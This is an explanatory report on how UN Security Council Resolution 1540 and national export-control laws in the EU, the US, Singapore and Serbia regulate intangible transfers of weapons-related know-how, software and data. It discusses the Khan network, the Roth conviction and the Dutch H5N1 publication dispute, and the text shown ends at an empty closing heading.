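# Intangible technology transfers under UN Security Council Resolution 1540: controls on weapons-related know-how, software and data

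## What does Resolution 1540 require states to do about know-how and data?

*Resolution 1540*, a binding UN Security Council decision of 28 April 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state actors, meaning people and organisations acting without the lawful authority of any state. States must also control the ingredients of such weapons, some of which are intangible. A rotor for a uranium centrifuge has to pass through customs, but the drawing a workshop needs to make it can be emailed, and an engineer who knows the drawing well enough can explain it in conversation.

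The usual tool is export control. A government lists sensitive items by their technical specifications and requires exporters to get a licence before sending them abroad. Many of these items are dual-use, meaning that they have ordinary civilian uses but could also serve a weapons programme, as a pump or a fermenter could. An intangible technology transfer is the passing of controlled software or technical knowledge without a physical object, for instance by download, phone call, lecture or practical help in a laboratory.

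### Why the Council acted in 2004

Governments had long treated proliferation as something that states did, and the main treaties reflect this. Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, an analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that their drafters wanted to stop weapons spreading from state to state, and that the treaties, with the possible exception of the Chemical Weapons Convention, were poorly equipped to deal with non-state actors. This weakness was known after the Aum Shinrikyo sect attacked Tokyo with nerve agent in 1995, but it reached the diplomatic agenda only after the attacks of September 2001. Informal groups of supplier states, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, could adjust their export guidelines quickly, but most states did not belong to them.

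In 2003 the world learned of a private network, led by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, that supplied sensitive nuclear technology. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes a wider worry about the "privatization of proliferation", in which manufacturers, shippers and brokers sold both "goods and knowledge" to governments that wanted such weapons. Khan's network supplied Libya with drawings for a nuclear warhead as well as centrifuge equipment. When a seller supplies a drawing rather than a part, the seller still has the design and the buyer can copy it, so seizing one copy at a port does nothing about the others.

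After the Khan case, as Ahlström notes, private individuals mattered as suppliers as well as would-be recipients, and the resolution's definition of a non-state actor covers both, whether they act for money or for a cause.

US President George W. Bush called for an anti-proliferation resolution in September 2003, and the United States negotiated a text among the Council's permanent members. Other states got an open meeting on the draft only six days before the vote. Most delegations that spoke agreed with its aim, but most also had reservations about the Council legislating for all UN members. India asked who would "monitor the monitors". The Council still adopted the text unanimously under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. Chatham House, in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), stressed that the resolution binds every UN member but does not authorise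 force. Ahlström examined whether the Council had exceeded its powers and found nothing in the Charter that made the resolution plainly unlawful. He suggested that the extent to which states carried it out would show whether they accepted it.

### What paragraphs 1, 2 and 3 oblige states to do

UN members have promised in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. So, in Ahlström's account, a paragraph in which the Council "decides" something creates a legal obligation, while one in which it "calls upon" or "encourages" states is a recommendation. Preambles create no obligations, though they help with interpretation. Paragraphs 1, 2 and 3 of Resolution 1540 all use "decides".

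Paragraph 1 bars governments themselves from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors who are trying to obtain, make, move or use the weapons or their means of delivery (missiles and other unmanned systems specially designed to carry them). Ahlström reads this as covering goods, technologies and money. A government laboratory that taught an armed group to grow a pathogen would breach the paragraph even if it supplied no physical material.

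Paragraph 2 requires each state to pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and finance. The wording does not limit assistance to physical goods, so teaching somebody to make nerve agent for an attack is assistance in any ordinary sense of the word, whether or not the recipe is on a control list.

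States have often tried to meet paragraph 2 with laws they passed for other purposes, which match its requirements poorly. In its *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016), the 1540 Committee, the Council's monitoring body for the resolution, observed that counter-terrorism instruments generally require terrorist intent, while Resolution 1540 does not. A person who sells weapons knowledge purely for profit could therefore fall outside those instruments. By April 2016 the Committee had found legal bans on assisting prohibited activities in 148 states for nuclear weapons, 166 for chemical weapons and 146 for biological weapons. It did not give separate figures for assistance through goods and assistance through teaching.

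Paragraph 3 is preventive and covers export control. It requires states to set up domestic controls against proliferation, including "appropriate controls over related materials". Sub-paragraphs (a) and (b) deal with accounting for, securing and physically protecting such items. Sub-paragraph (c) deals with border checks and policing against illicit trafficking and brokering.

Sub-paragraph (d) matters most for know-how. It requires "appropriate effective national export and trans-shipment controls", which a state has to back with several kinds of law:

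- rules on export, re-export, transit and trans-shipment (the transfer of cargo from one carrier to another on its way);
- controls on the money and services behind a shipment, such as financing and transport;
- end-user controls, which are checks on who will finally receive the item;
- criminal or civil penalties for violations.

Paragraph 3 is also broader than the paragraphs around it, because it does not limit the controls to non-state recipients. As worded, the controls should also cover a private company's sale to a foreign government's weapons programme, which is the kind of sale Khan made.

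### How "technology" brings know-how into the resolution

The export controls in paragraph 3(d) apply to "such items", which refers back to "related materials". That term includes technology as well as physical materials such as uranium and precursor chemicals. A footnote to the resolution limits it to items that a "relevant" multilateral treaty or arrangement covers, or that appear on a national control list, and that "could be used for the design, development, production or use" of the weapons or their means of delivery. The footnote names technology alongside materials and equipment.

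So "related materials" can include technology. The footnote does not define technology, but the supplier groups define it as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed product. Since the footnote relies on their lists, it would be strange to read the word more narrowly. Khan's centrifuge drawings are related materials, whether on paper or in a digital file.

The definition leaves a large gap, however, because information outside every treaty, arrangement and national list is not a related material, no matter how dangerous it is. Suppose a chemist finds a new route to a toxic agent that no list describes. Paragraph 3 does not require a state to control that finding until somebody lists it. Paragraphs 1 and 2 would still apply if the chemist passed it to a group that was building a weapon, but by then prevention would mostly have failed. Some states narrow this gap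 with catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted items with a suspected weapons use. The Committee counted 60 such states in 2016.

As Ahlström complains, the resolution also leaves unclear which treaties and arrangements count and whose national list is relevant. States do not have to keep a list. In paragraph 6, the Council only recognises that control lists are useful and calls upon states to develop them "when necessary". The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* confirms that the Committee neither endorses nor requires any particular list and that each state may adopt the ones it considers appropriate.

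A state probably cannot escape the duty by having no control list, at least on the resolution's wording. The definition of related materials includes technology covered by "relevant" multilateral treaties and arrangements or included on national control lists, so technology that the Nuclear Suppliers Group lists qualifies whether or not a given country has copied the entry into its own law. A government outside the group might reply that an arrangement it never joined is not "relevant" to it. The resolution does not settle the matter, and because the Council published no drafting record, there is no obvious place to look for the answer.

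### Is control of intangible transfers a duty?

The words "intangible transfer" do not appear in the 2004 text. They do appear in Resolution 2325 of December 2016, which the United Nations printed in full in *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2325 (2016), Calling for Framework to Keep Terrorists* (2016). In paragraph 13 the Council encourages states, "as appropriate", to control who can gain access to "intangible transfers of technology" and to any information that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems. Resolution 2663 of November 2022 repeats the point only in its preamble, where it has even less legal weight.

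Resolution 2325 only encourages states to control intangible transfers, and adds "as appropriate", which can be read as an admission that controlling emails and lectures was always optional. If paragraph 3(d) of Resolution 1540 already required these controls, the Council would have had little reason to encourage them twelve years later. In the next paragraph of Resolution 2325, the Council "Recalls its decision" that all states shall establish domestic controls, including over related materials, but it did not use such binding language for intangible transfers. The duty in Resolution 1540 is flexible in any case. Controls must be "appropriate" and "effective", but the resolution sets no test for either word, and Ahlström concludes that the judgement essentially falls to each state.

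The opposite reading is that Resolution 1540 already requires states to control intangible transfers. Its footnote includes technology among related materials, states must have effective export controls over related materials, and there is no exception for technology sent electronically. If a country requires a licence to post a centrifuge drawing abroad but lets anyone email it, exporters can easily avoid the control, so it would be hard to call effective. Paragraph 13 of Resolution 2325 cannot have repealed any of this, because that resolution opens by reiterating the decisions and requirements of Resolution 1540.

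Paragraph 13 also covers more than paragraph 3(d). "Information that could be used" for the weapons need not be on any list, so encouraging states to control it adds something even if they already had a binding duty to control listed technology. This explains the second half of the paragraph better than the first. "Intangible transfers of technology" must include transfers of listed technology, and that overlap with paragraph 3(d) is awkward for anyone who thinks the duty was clear all along.

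On balance, the 2004 text better supports the duty reading, but the duty is fairly limited. A state must have some effective control over the export of listed technology, and a control that covers only paper and disks is hard to defend. The resolution leaves national law to decide whether a conversation or a university course counts as an "export". States are only encouraged to control unlisted information, unless passing it on amounts to the support or assistance that paragraphs 1 and 2 forbid.

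Early practice was a long way from a universal duty. Ahlström reports the Committee's figures from April 2006: 129 states had submitted reports, 80 of them had some export controls on weapons-related items, and 38 controlled intangible transfers. Ten years later the Committee published numbers for technology on control lists, which is a related question but not the same one:

| Field | States listing related materials, 2016 | States including technology, 2016 | States including technology, 2011 |
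|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 94 | 73 | 69 |
| Chemical | 108 | 71 | 68 |
| Biological | 77 | 70 | 67 |

In the chemical field, 37 more states listed the materials than included the technology. Even a law that names a technology can miss intangible transfers if it defines "export" as the movement of goods across a frontier. The low numbers give little reason to think that governments share a belief in a strict duty to control these transfers. They also do not prove that governments consider such controls optional, because many lack the staff and legislation for export control of any kind.

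### How the Committee keeps watch

The 1540 Committee consists of all fifteen members of the Security Council, assisted by a group of up to nine experts. It is not a sanctions committee, and it does not investigate or prosecute violations. The 2004 resolution provides no penalty for a state that ignores it. According to the Stimson Center, the experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government unprompted and may not directly suggest how a state might best implement the resolution.

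Most of the Committee's information comes from the states themselves. The Council "called upon" each state to submit a first report within six months, wording that suggests a recommendation rather than an obligation, and 59 states met the deadline. By 1 January 2023, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report, and 124 of these had provided additional information.

The experts use these reports and official government sources to fill in a matrix for each country, a long grid of possible measures. The state can comment on its matrix before the Committee approves it. The Chaudfontaine Group (2026), a think tank on strategic trade controls, calls the matrices a "useful reference tool" for arranging technical assistance and identifying the main elements of a control system.

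The matrices are much less useful as a measure of compliance. An "X" means the Committee considers that the state has taken steps or has cited a legal basis for them. The Committee says this does not necessarily mean the state has fully met its obligation. A question mark means the references may be incomplete or irrelevant, and a blank means only that nobody has supplied or found any information.

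In 2016 the matrices recorded 43 per cent of the possible border and export control measures. Regional figures ranged from 18 per cent in Africa to 90 per cent in the group of Western European and other states. For accounting and physical security, the overall figure was 42 per cent.

These percentages count a state with a large chemical industry and a small island state equally. They can also change when no law has changed. The Committee attributed a small fall in measures for securing biological materials between 2011 and 2016 to its experts reading the laws more rigorously. The most important limitation is that a recorded law does not show enforcement. A country can have a statute that covers electronic transfers and sets a penalty, but never have examined one of those transfers.

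The Committee is unlikely to become much more intrusive soon. In the 2016 debate, New Zealand's foreign minister complained of an "extraordinary aversion" among some Council members to common-sense ideas, while China warned against measures that would impinge on sovereignty. The disagreement persisted in 2022, when the Council unanimously renewed the Committee's mandate in its *Resolution 2663 (2022)*. *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (United Nations, 2022) reports that Britain and the United States both regretted that one member, which they did not name, had blocked stronger provisions. The mandate now runs until 30 November 2032, and the Committee must hold its next comprehensive review before December 2027.

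## How do export controls reach an email, a download or a lesson?

Resolution 1540 leaves each state to decide how to control technology, and states that control it mostly use the licensing system they already had for goods. The exporter works out whether a drawing or a file needs a licence and applies for one if it does. An unlicensed email doesn't pass through customs, where officers might catch an unlicensed machine.

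Drug companies and breweries grow microbes in fermenters, but a large, well-sealed fermenter could also grow a pathogen for a weapon, so the Australia Group, the supplier group for chemical and biological items, has put some models on its control list. Suppose a company emails the production drawings for a listed model to a customer in Brazil, stores a copy on a foreign server, explains the drawings to the customer by telephone, and shows them to a Brazilian engineer visiting its factory.

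### Which drawings need a licence

A drawing usually needs a licence because of the product it describes, so the company starts by looking up the fermenter on a control list. In the EU, this is Annex I of the Dual-Use Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2021/821*), which applies directly in all 27 member states. The annex merges the lists of the four supplier groups (the export control regimes) and has more than 1,800 items. *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade software firm AEB, dates the latest update to 19 November 2026. The US counterpart is the Commerce Control List, part of the Export Administration Regulations.

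The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted in June 2026 that many non-members also use the regimes' lists as their main reference. It also reported that Russia, which belongs to three of the four regimes, has been vetoing new entries.

Even if the fermenter is on the list, much of the information about it is not controlled. Controls apply to technology only if it is "required" for developing, producing or using the product. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which set out the previous version of the EU list, limits "required" technology to the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or extending the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

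If the fermenter's entry depends on its volume and its ability to keep aerosols from escaping, drawings of the seals and exhaust filters probably meet the test. A drawing of the steel stand does not, although nobody could build the complete machine without one. The vessel wall is a harder case, because volume is one of the listed features but any competent tank-maker knows how to build a bigger tank.

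Under the EU list, the seal drawings stay under control even if the customer wants them for an ordinary brewery tank that is not on any list. Once the company has a licence to export the fermenter, it can also send the minimum information needed to install, run and repair it. Production drawings go well beyond that minimum, so they need their own licence. The wording for nuclear goods looks broader. It covers technology "directly associated with" them, so a centrifuge drawing does not have to meet the "peculiarly responsible" test to be controlled.

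Software has a separate test. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI explained in 2026 that software generally needs a licence if a list describes it directly, or if it is "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a listed item. An off-the-shelf drawing program would not meet this test even if the company used it for every part of the fermenter. A program the company wrote to machine the seals might, if the list has a software entry for that kind of product. Brockmann adds that some states interpret the phrase more strictly than others, so the same program could need a licence in one country but not in another. Published information and basic research have separate exemptions.

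### What counts as an export

Technology takes the form of technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training, advice and the transfer of working skills. Bromley and Maletta (2018), in *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, reviewed past cases of proliferation and found that data often had little impact unless somebody also supplied the knowledge to use it. Data and assistance both often achieved less without controlled physical goods. They cautioned that the effect of any one transfer is hard to isolate.

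Under the Dual-Use Regulation, an export includes sending software or technology outside the EU's customs territory by email, fax or any other electronic means. It also includes describing the technology over the telephone to someone outside that territory, or making it available to them electronically. A company can therefore export a drawing by giving a customer in Brazil a login to the server in Munich where the drawing is stored. An email from Lyon to Munich is not normally an export, but a short list of especially sensitive items needs a licence even for transfers within the EU.

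The US Export Administration Regulations also cover transmission abroad by any means. Under their deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Letting someone read a drawing or talking them through it can be a release.

For the fermenter company, assuming that the drawings meet the "required" test and that nobody suspects a weapons use, the rules work out roughly as follows:

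| Act | Company in the EU | Company in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the drawings to Brazil | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Stores them on a foreign server | Needs a licence on the regulation's wording, but national practice varies | Needs no licence if it meets strict encryption and location conditions; otherwise it depends on the country |
| Explains them by telephone | Needs a licence if the call conveys the controlled technology | Needs a licence if the call conveys the controlled technology |
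| Shows them to the visiting engineer | Needs no licence | Needs a licence, as a deemed export to Brazil |

The rules also depend on the destination. The EU requires an authorisation to export a listed item to any country, but for close partners such as Japan the exporter can use a general authorisation, which is a standing permission with conditions. The United States generally requires no licence to send fermenter technology to other members of the Australia Group, which does not include Brazil.

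Storage on foreign servers is the least settled of the four acts. When the company uploads the drawings to a server abroad, it has sent them "to a destination outside" the EU, even if nobody there ever opens the file. The regulation's preamble recommends general licences or "harmonised interpretations" for such transmissions. Since 2016, the United States has not counted storing unclassified technology abroad as an export if the owner encrypts it end to end to a set standard and does not deliberately store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. Knowingly giving a foreign person the decryption key needs the same permission as giving them the technology itself.

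Bromley and Maletta found in 2018 that EU governments disagreed about cloud storage, about deemed exports, and about when to issue individual or open licences. The 2021 regulation addressed some of these differences by introducing a common definition of technical assistance and a general authorisation for certain software and technology that companies send within their corporate group. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) reports that in 2022 national experts "started discussions" on common guidelines for intangible transfers, but it mentions no finished text.

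The two systems differ most in how they treat the visiting engineer. In the EU, showing and explaining the drawings face to face counts as technical assistance. Since 2021, this has included help given to a resident of a non-EU country who is temporarily in the EU. The company needs a licence only if the authorities have told it that the items may be meant for one of the weapons or military uses in the regulation. If the company knows of such a use, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Help for residents of close partner countries is exempt from both requirements.

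Hughes Hubbard's *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters Into Force*, a law firm's overview, compares the EU rule to the US deemed export rule but notes that the US rule requires an actual release of technology. The EU rule also depends on where a person lives, whereas the US rule depends on citizenship or permanent residency. A Brazilian engineer who has settled in Germany and works for a company there is outside the EU rule. The same engineer on a temporary work visa in Ohio is a foreign person, and the employer may need a licence before showing them the drawings. The US rule also matters to European firms, because US re-export rules apply to American technology abroad. Bromley and Maletta list keeping track of employees' nationalities among the burdens on companies.

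Under the EU approach, the company needs a licence to explain the seals to the engineer by telephone, but not to give the same explanation in person when the engineer visits. Past cases suggest that the visit could be more useful to a weapons programme, since it can include practical demonstration. There is a practical case for the lighter rule, because licensing every technical discussion with a foreign visitor would overwhelm companies and officials. If the engineer took copies home, that would still be an export.

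### When the product is on no list

If the fermenter is slightly too small for the list, the company may still need a licence under a catch-all control, which depends on the intended use. Under the Dual-Use Regulation, this control again applies when the authorities warn the company that the items may be meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for missiles that could carry them, or for certain military uses. A company that knows of such a use must notify the authorities. "Items" includes software and technology, so these rules cover the drawings as well as the vessel.

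Member states can go further and require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) shows that 15 of the 27 have done so, as have two of Belgium's regions. A company with grounds to suspect its Brazilian customer would need a licence in Sweden, but not in Germany or France. The United States requires knowledge, but its regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to learn the facts.

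Six EU states and the Flemish Region of Belgium have notified measures that extend their controls to technical assistance for unlisted products. The Netherlands bans assistance for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons outright, while the others require a licence once the authorities have issued a warning. The notice listing these measures covers only this part of the regulation, so a state marked "no" may have other laws against helping a weapons programme.

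Catch-all controls work better for goods than for emails because goods take longer to send. An authority that hears about a suspicious order for a machine may have weeks to warn the manufacturer before the machine ships, but it can stop an email only if it hears about the deal before the email is sent.

### Singapore and Serbia

Singapore belongs to none of the four regimes. *Elaborating a Strategic Trade System of Dual-Use Items* (Michel, Paile-Calvo and Vella, 2024) reports that it became the first country in South-East Asia with export control legislation when it enacted its Strategic Goods (Control) Act in 2003, a year before Resolution 1540. The government was reacting to the attacks of September 2001 and the arrest of Jemaah Islamiyah members who were plotting attacks in Singapore. It also worried that smugglers would exploit its port, the world's busiest for transhipment.

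Besides cargo, the Act controls sending listed technology electronically from Singapore and making it available there for people abroad to access. A Singaporean fermenter company would need a permit to email its drawings to Brazil, much as a European company would.

Serbia belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not to the other three regimes. It copies the EU list into its own law every year, which takes one or two months. Its controls cover both tangible and intangible transfers, but Michel and colleagues reported in 2024 that the catch-all applied only to exports, not to technical assistance. Drawings of the small, unlisted fermenter could therefore need a licence, while a training course on how to build it would not. A replacement law modelled on the 2021 EU regulation was then being adopted.

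### How authorities find a transfer they cannot see

Authorities depend heavily on exporters to document their own transfers. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation requires exporters to keep records for at least five years after the end of the year of export, and Serbia requires ten. The EU rule seems to have been written with physical goods in mind, since it mentions invoices, manifests and dispatch documents. The records must identify the quantity of the items, as well as the sender and recipient. An email leaves some trace, but a telephone call may leave none unless somebody writes a note. Providers of technical assistance must also keep records of which items they helped with, when and in which countries.

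Licensing gives the authorities another source of information. In 2022, 7,033 exporters were using EU general authorisations, which require them to register or notify the authorities. A global licence covers many shipments to several customers or countries, and companies normally need an internal compliance programme to get one. The programme's procedures include screening customers and controlling access to sensitive files. The prospect of an easier licence gives companies a reason to set up a programme. Serbia issued only individual licences, and Michel and colleagues report that its companies therefore had little motivation to adopt such programmes.

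Compliance takes a lot of work, even for a willing company. Bromley and Maletta write that a firm may have to record every email, upload and download that contains controlled technology, and check a presentation against the nationalities of its audience. Brockmann warned in 2026 that some companies and researchers may not even realise that they are exporters.

Inspectors can check the records after a transfer. EU governments must give their authorities the power to gather information on any transaction involving dual-use items, and this power may include entering a company's premises. For intangible transfers, Brockmann points to specialised audits that use digital forensics to recover and analyse data from computers and servers. An auditor could compare the fermenter company's licences with its email archive and the log of who opened the drawings. This can prove a violation, but only after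 the customer has received the drawings.

The European Commission counted 1,062 compliance audits, 110 reported infringements and 30 penalties across the EU in 2022. The equivalent of 392 full-time staff administered the controls. These numbers are small compared with the 138,764 authorisations and notifications that year, although many of those were routine uses of general authorisations. The Commission does not separate intangible transfers from shipments of goods, so all 30 penalties could concern physical exports.

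John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to control small drones with plasma devices. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to the project's technical data without a licence, and took project documents on a trip to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year prison sentence. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011.

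The charges came under the law on military exports, which is stricter than the dual-use rules but also treats disclosure to a foreign person inside the country as an export. Giving the students access to the data was much like showing the fermenter drawings to the visiting engineer, since neither involved a border crossing that would alert customs. Prosecutors had to prove that he broke the law wilfully, and they could rely on the university's export control officer, who had warned him that the rules applied to the project.

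## Where do the controls conflict with open research and teaching?

Unlike Roth's work on Air Force drones, most university research never needs an export licence, because two exemptions remove it from technology controls. One covers information in the public domain and the other covers basic scientific research. Both come from the supplier groups' control lists.

The exemptions also affect what Resolution 1540 requires of governments, because its definition of related materials relies partly on those lists. A state therefore probably does not breach paragraph 3 by letting its scientists publish basic research freely, but the ban on assisting non-state actors still applies.

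### Published information and basic research

Under the EU list, information is in the public domain if it "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright doesn't count as a restriction, so an ordinary textbook qualifies. An unpublished manuscript apparently doesn't qualify, even if its author plans to publish it soon. A scientist may therefore need a licence to send a foreign journal information that will need no licence once the journal publishes it. The US dual-use rules avoid this by treating a manuscript as published when a researcher submits it to a journal intending to make it public.

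The second exemption covers work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". In *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, Charatsis traces this wording to the Frascati Manual, an OECD handbook for collecting statistics on research spending. The manual recognises that scientists often do basic research with future applications in mind, but the export rules do not say how to treat such work. One participant in an interview study that Charatsis cites asked how anybody walking into a laboratory could tell basic research from applied.

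The United States has a different test. Its exemption for "fundamental research" includes applied research if scientists would ordinarily publish the results and have not accepted secrecy restrictions. This test is easier to apply, but Charatsis points out that secrecy is a poor guide to danger. An academic may want to publish a dangerous discovery, and the processes a company keeps secret may be harmless.

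The American exemption for open research did not cover Roth's drone project. His conviction also concerned military technology, not weapons of mass destruction, so it is a weak guide to the legal position of a biologist who wants to publish.

### The Dutch bird flu case

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets because their airways resemble those of humans. H5N1 rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The US National Institutes of Health had funded the project to find out whether the virus might evolve this ability in nature. The team submitted its paper to *Science*, an American journal.

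US officials consulted a biosecurity advisory board. The board had no legal power over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). It first recommended omitting details that could help someone misuse the work. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, and the board then voted twelve to six to support publishing a revised manuscript.

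The Dutch government used export control law instead. Ministers told parliament in a letter dated 7 March 2012, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, that sending detailed information about the virus out of the EU required a licence. They had already issued one, with strict conditions, so that a small group of health experts could discuss the findings at the meeting in Geneva. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* quotes Fouchier as saying, "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript." The maximum penalty for exporting without a licence was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. But he applied under protest on 24 April and received the licence three days later. *Science* published the paper in June.

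Licensing officers normally ask who will receive an item and what they will do with it. Anyone can read a journal article, and the officers can't know how readers will use it. The authorities treated Fouchier as the exporter and publication in an American journal as the end use. Charatsis suggests that their real purpose may have been to hold the information back everywhere while the government weighed the risks.

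Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court. Both sides accepted that the virus was on the EU list and that the list also controlled technology relating to it, so the outcome depended on whether either of two exemptions applied. On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government on both exemptions.

Fouchier's side argued that the methods were already in the public domain because other scientists had described them. The court found that the team's choices had led to new results, and it took the journal's interest as a sign that the results were novel. This reasoning fits the wording of the exemption, but because journals want new results, it also means that hardly any manuscript worth publishing is in the public domain before publication.

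Fouchier argued that the work was basic research because the team wanted to understand how flu viruses become transmissible between mammals. The ministry replied that the overall aim might be fundamental, but the individual stages had practical objectives. The court agreed that making the virus airborne was a practical goal. This part of the judgment is less convincing, because the exemption depends on what the work is "principally" for, which suggests looking at the project as a whole. Most experiments involve getting something to happen in a laboratory, so a court that looks at each step separately will count very few of them as basic research.

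The court read both exemptions narrowly because it considered non-proliferation the main purpose of the EU regulation, whose preamble refers to Resolution 1540. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, reports that the court also argued that letting researchers decide for themselves whether their work was basic would compromise the state's duties under the resolution. That is a good reason to give officials the final say on whether an exemption applies, but it does not show that Resolution 1540 obliged the Netherlands to require a license for this paper. The resolution requires only "appropriate" controls and does not mention either exemption.

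Fouchier also objected that no other EU country would have demanded a licence. The judges dismissed this as hypothetical. However, Charatsis writes that Germany and Britain, which was then an EU member, based their versions of the basic-research exemption on whether research was proprietary or public.

In 2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem judgment without deciding whether it was correct. It found that the Haarlem court should not have heard the case, because Erasmus had received a licence with no conditions and a win could not have improved its position. The appeal court would not rule merely to settle future cases.

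The appeal therefore left open whether the research was basic and whether the government had the right to demand a licence. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the government believed the proceedings had vindicated its approach. That overstates the result, because the only judgment in its favour no longer stood. In the same article, Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, said the common opinion was that scientists still needed to ask for a licence. Anyone who wanted to test the rule would have to go to court before applying for a licence.

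Neither court said whether the rule covers a conference talk or a paper in a Dutch journal, which readers abroad can open within minutes. Fouchier had already announced his main results at a conference in Malta.

### Should universities face tighter controls?

In *Science, research, and United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2020), Cartagena Núñez, a former head of non-proliferation at Spain's foreign ministry, argues that academic collaboration is a gap in the system. Cartagena Núñez writes that governments have detailed rules for machines but no agreed way to handle an informal message between colleagues of different nationalities or a paper handed out at a seminar. Researchers with peaceful aims can still pass on something a weapons programme needs.

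That risk is real, but the article's historical evidence for it is weak. Cartagena Núñez says that many large proliferation networks began in peaceful research projects, and gives Khan as the example because of his contacts at European universities. But Khan took his centrifuge designs from the Dutch uranium-enrichment industry, where he worked for an engineering firm, so rules for university seminars would not have stopped him.

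Cartagena Núñez proposes a discussion forum for academia rather than a new licence requirement. It would be the equivalent of the "Wiesbaden process", a series of conferences on Resolution 1540 for governments and industry. Germany started the series, and South Korea, Mexico and India later held regional versions. At the academic forum, export control officials would meet universities, scientific associations and the supplier groups. They could agree on a definition of fundamental research and collect examples of good self-regulation, such as ethics committees and codes of conduct. Cartagena Núñez hoped that the 1540 Committee's comprehensive review would launch the forum, but the review ended in 2022 without creating one.

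In the H5N1 case, a code of conduct helped less than an agreed definition would have. Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch biosecurity code of 2007 and, according to van der Bruggen, used the code when he started the project. Van der Bruggen thought such a code makes scientists think about misuse but cannot settle whether a particular experiment is acceptable.

The Royal Academy recommended a permanent commission that scientists could consult on that question from the funding stage onwards. The government rejected this in October 2014, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Early advice would be less disruptive than a licence demand when a paper is ready to print, but it could still miss dangerous results, since Fouchier's own team was surprised by what it found.

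Reviewing papers for export licences also takes time and expertise. Charatsis cites an estimate by the European Society for Virology that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 manuscripts a year with information on listed pathogens. A licensing office could probably handle 100 more applications, but it would need people who understand virology, and a delay during an outbreak could be harmful. Universities also need compliance staff, which many American ones have had for years. In 2021 the European Commission published a non-binding recommendation on how research organisations can set up compliance programmes.

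The controls would do more serious harm if they blocked research that protects people. Supporters of publishing the H5N1 paper argued that it would help laboratories watch for the dangerous mutations in wild viruses and test vaccines before a pandemic began. Some members of the US advisory board doubted that disease surveillance was good enough to catch such a virus in time.

The security benefit of holding the paper back was just as uncertain. Fouchier and two colleagues said that people with bad intentions could already find the methods elsewhere. Enemark answers that a paper that gathers scattered information into one clear account reduces the time and skill its reader needs. But he also cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that using acquired knowledge depends heavily on organisation and management, which are hard to transfer.

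Enemark proposes a permit to send the full findings only to named scientists who need them. He argues that EU law gave the Dutch government only two choices, to censor the paper or to allow full publication. The licence for the Geneva meeting suggests a third already existed, because it let a small group see the details under conditions. Doing this routinely would be harder, because somebody would have to choose the recipients, and the scientists left out might be the ones who face the next outbreak.

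### Students, nationality and North Korea

Governments can also control who comes to study. Under Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, students from many countries need a certificate before they can get a visa to study certain sensitive subjects. The scheme mostly affects postgraduates, since undergraduate courses teach public knowledge. Vetting students before teaching starts means nobody has to monitor each lesson, but it can put students under suspicion because of their nationality.

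To carry out a 2006 Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, the Netherlands barred Iranian nationals from certain courses and nuclear sites unless the government exempted them. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination because the state had not justified singling out people by nationality.

The Security Council itself restricts teaching on the basis of nationality in the case of North Korea. Under Resolution 2270 of March 2016, all states "shall prevent specialized teaching or training" of North Korean nationals in subjects that could contribute to the country's nuclear or missile programmes, including advanced physics, nuclear engineering and aerospace engineering. Resolution 2321 added more subjects in November 2016, including advanced materials science and advanced chemical engineering.

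The North Korean ban has no exception for published information or basic research. A university needs no export licence to teach advanced physics from a textbook, but it may not give a North Korean student specialised training in the subject. Resolution 1540 does not name any country or academic subject, or mention teaching, so it does not require governments to exclude students of any nationality.

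### The dispute over peaceful use

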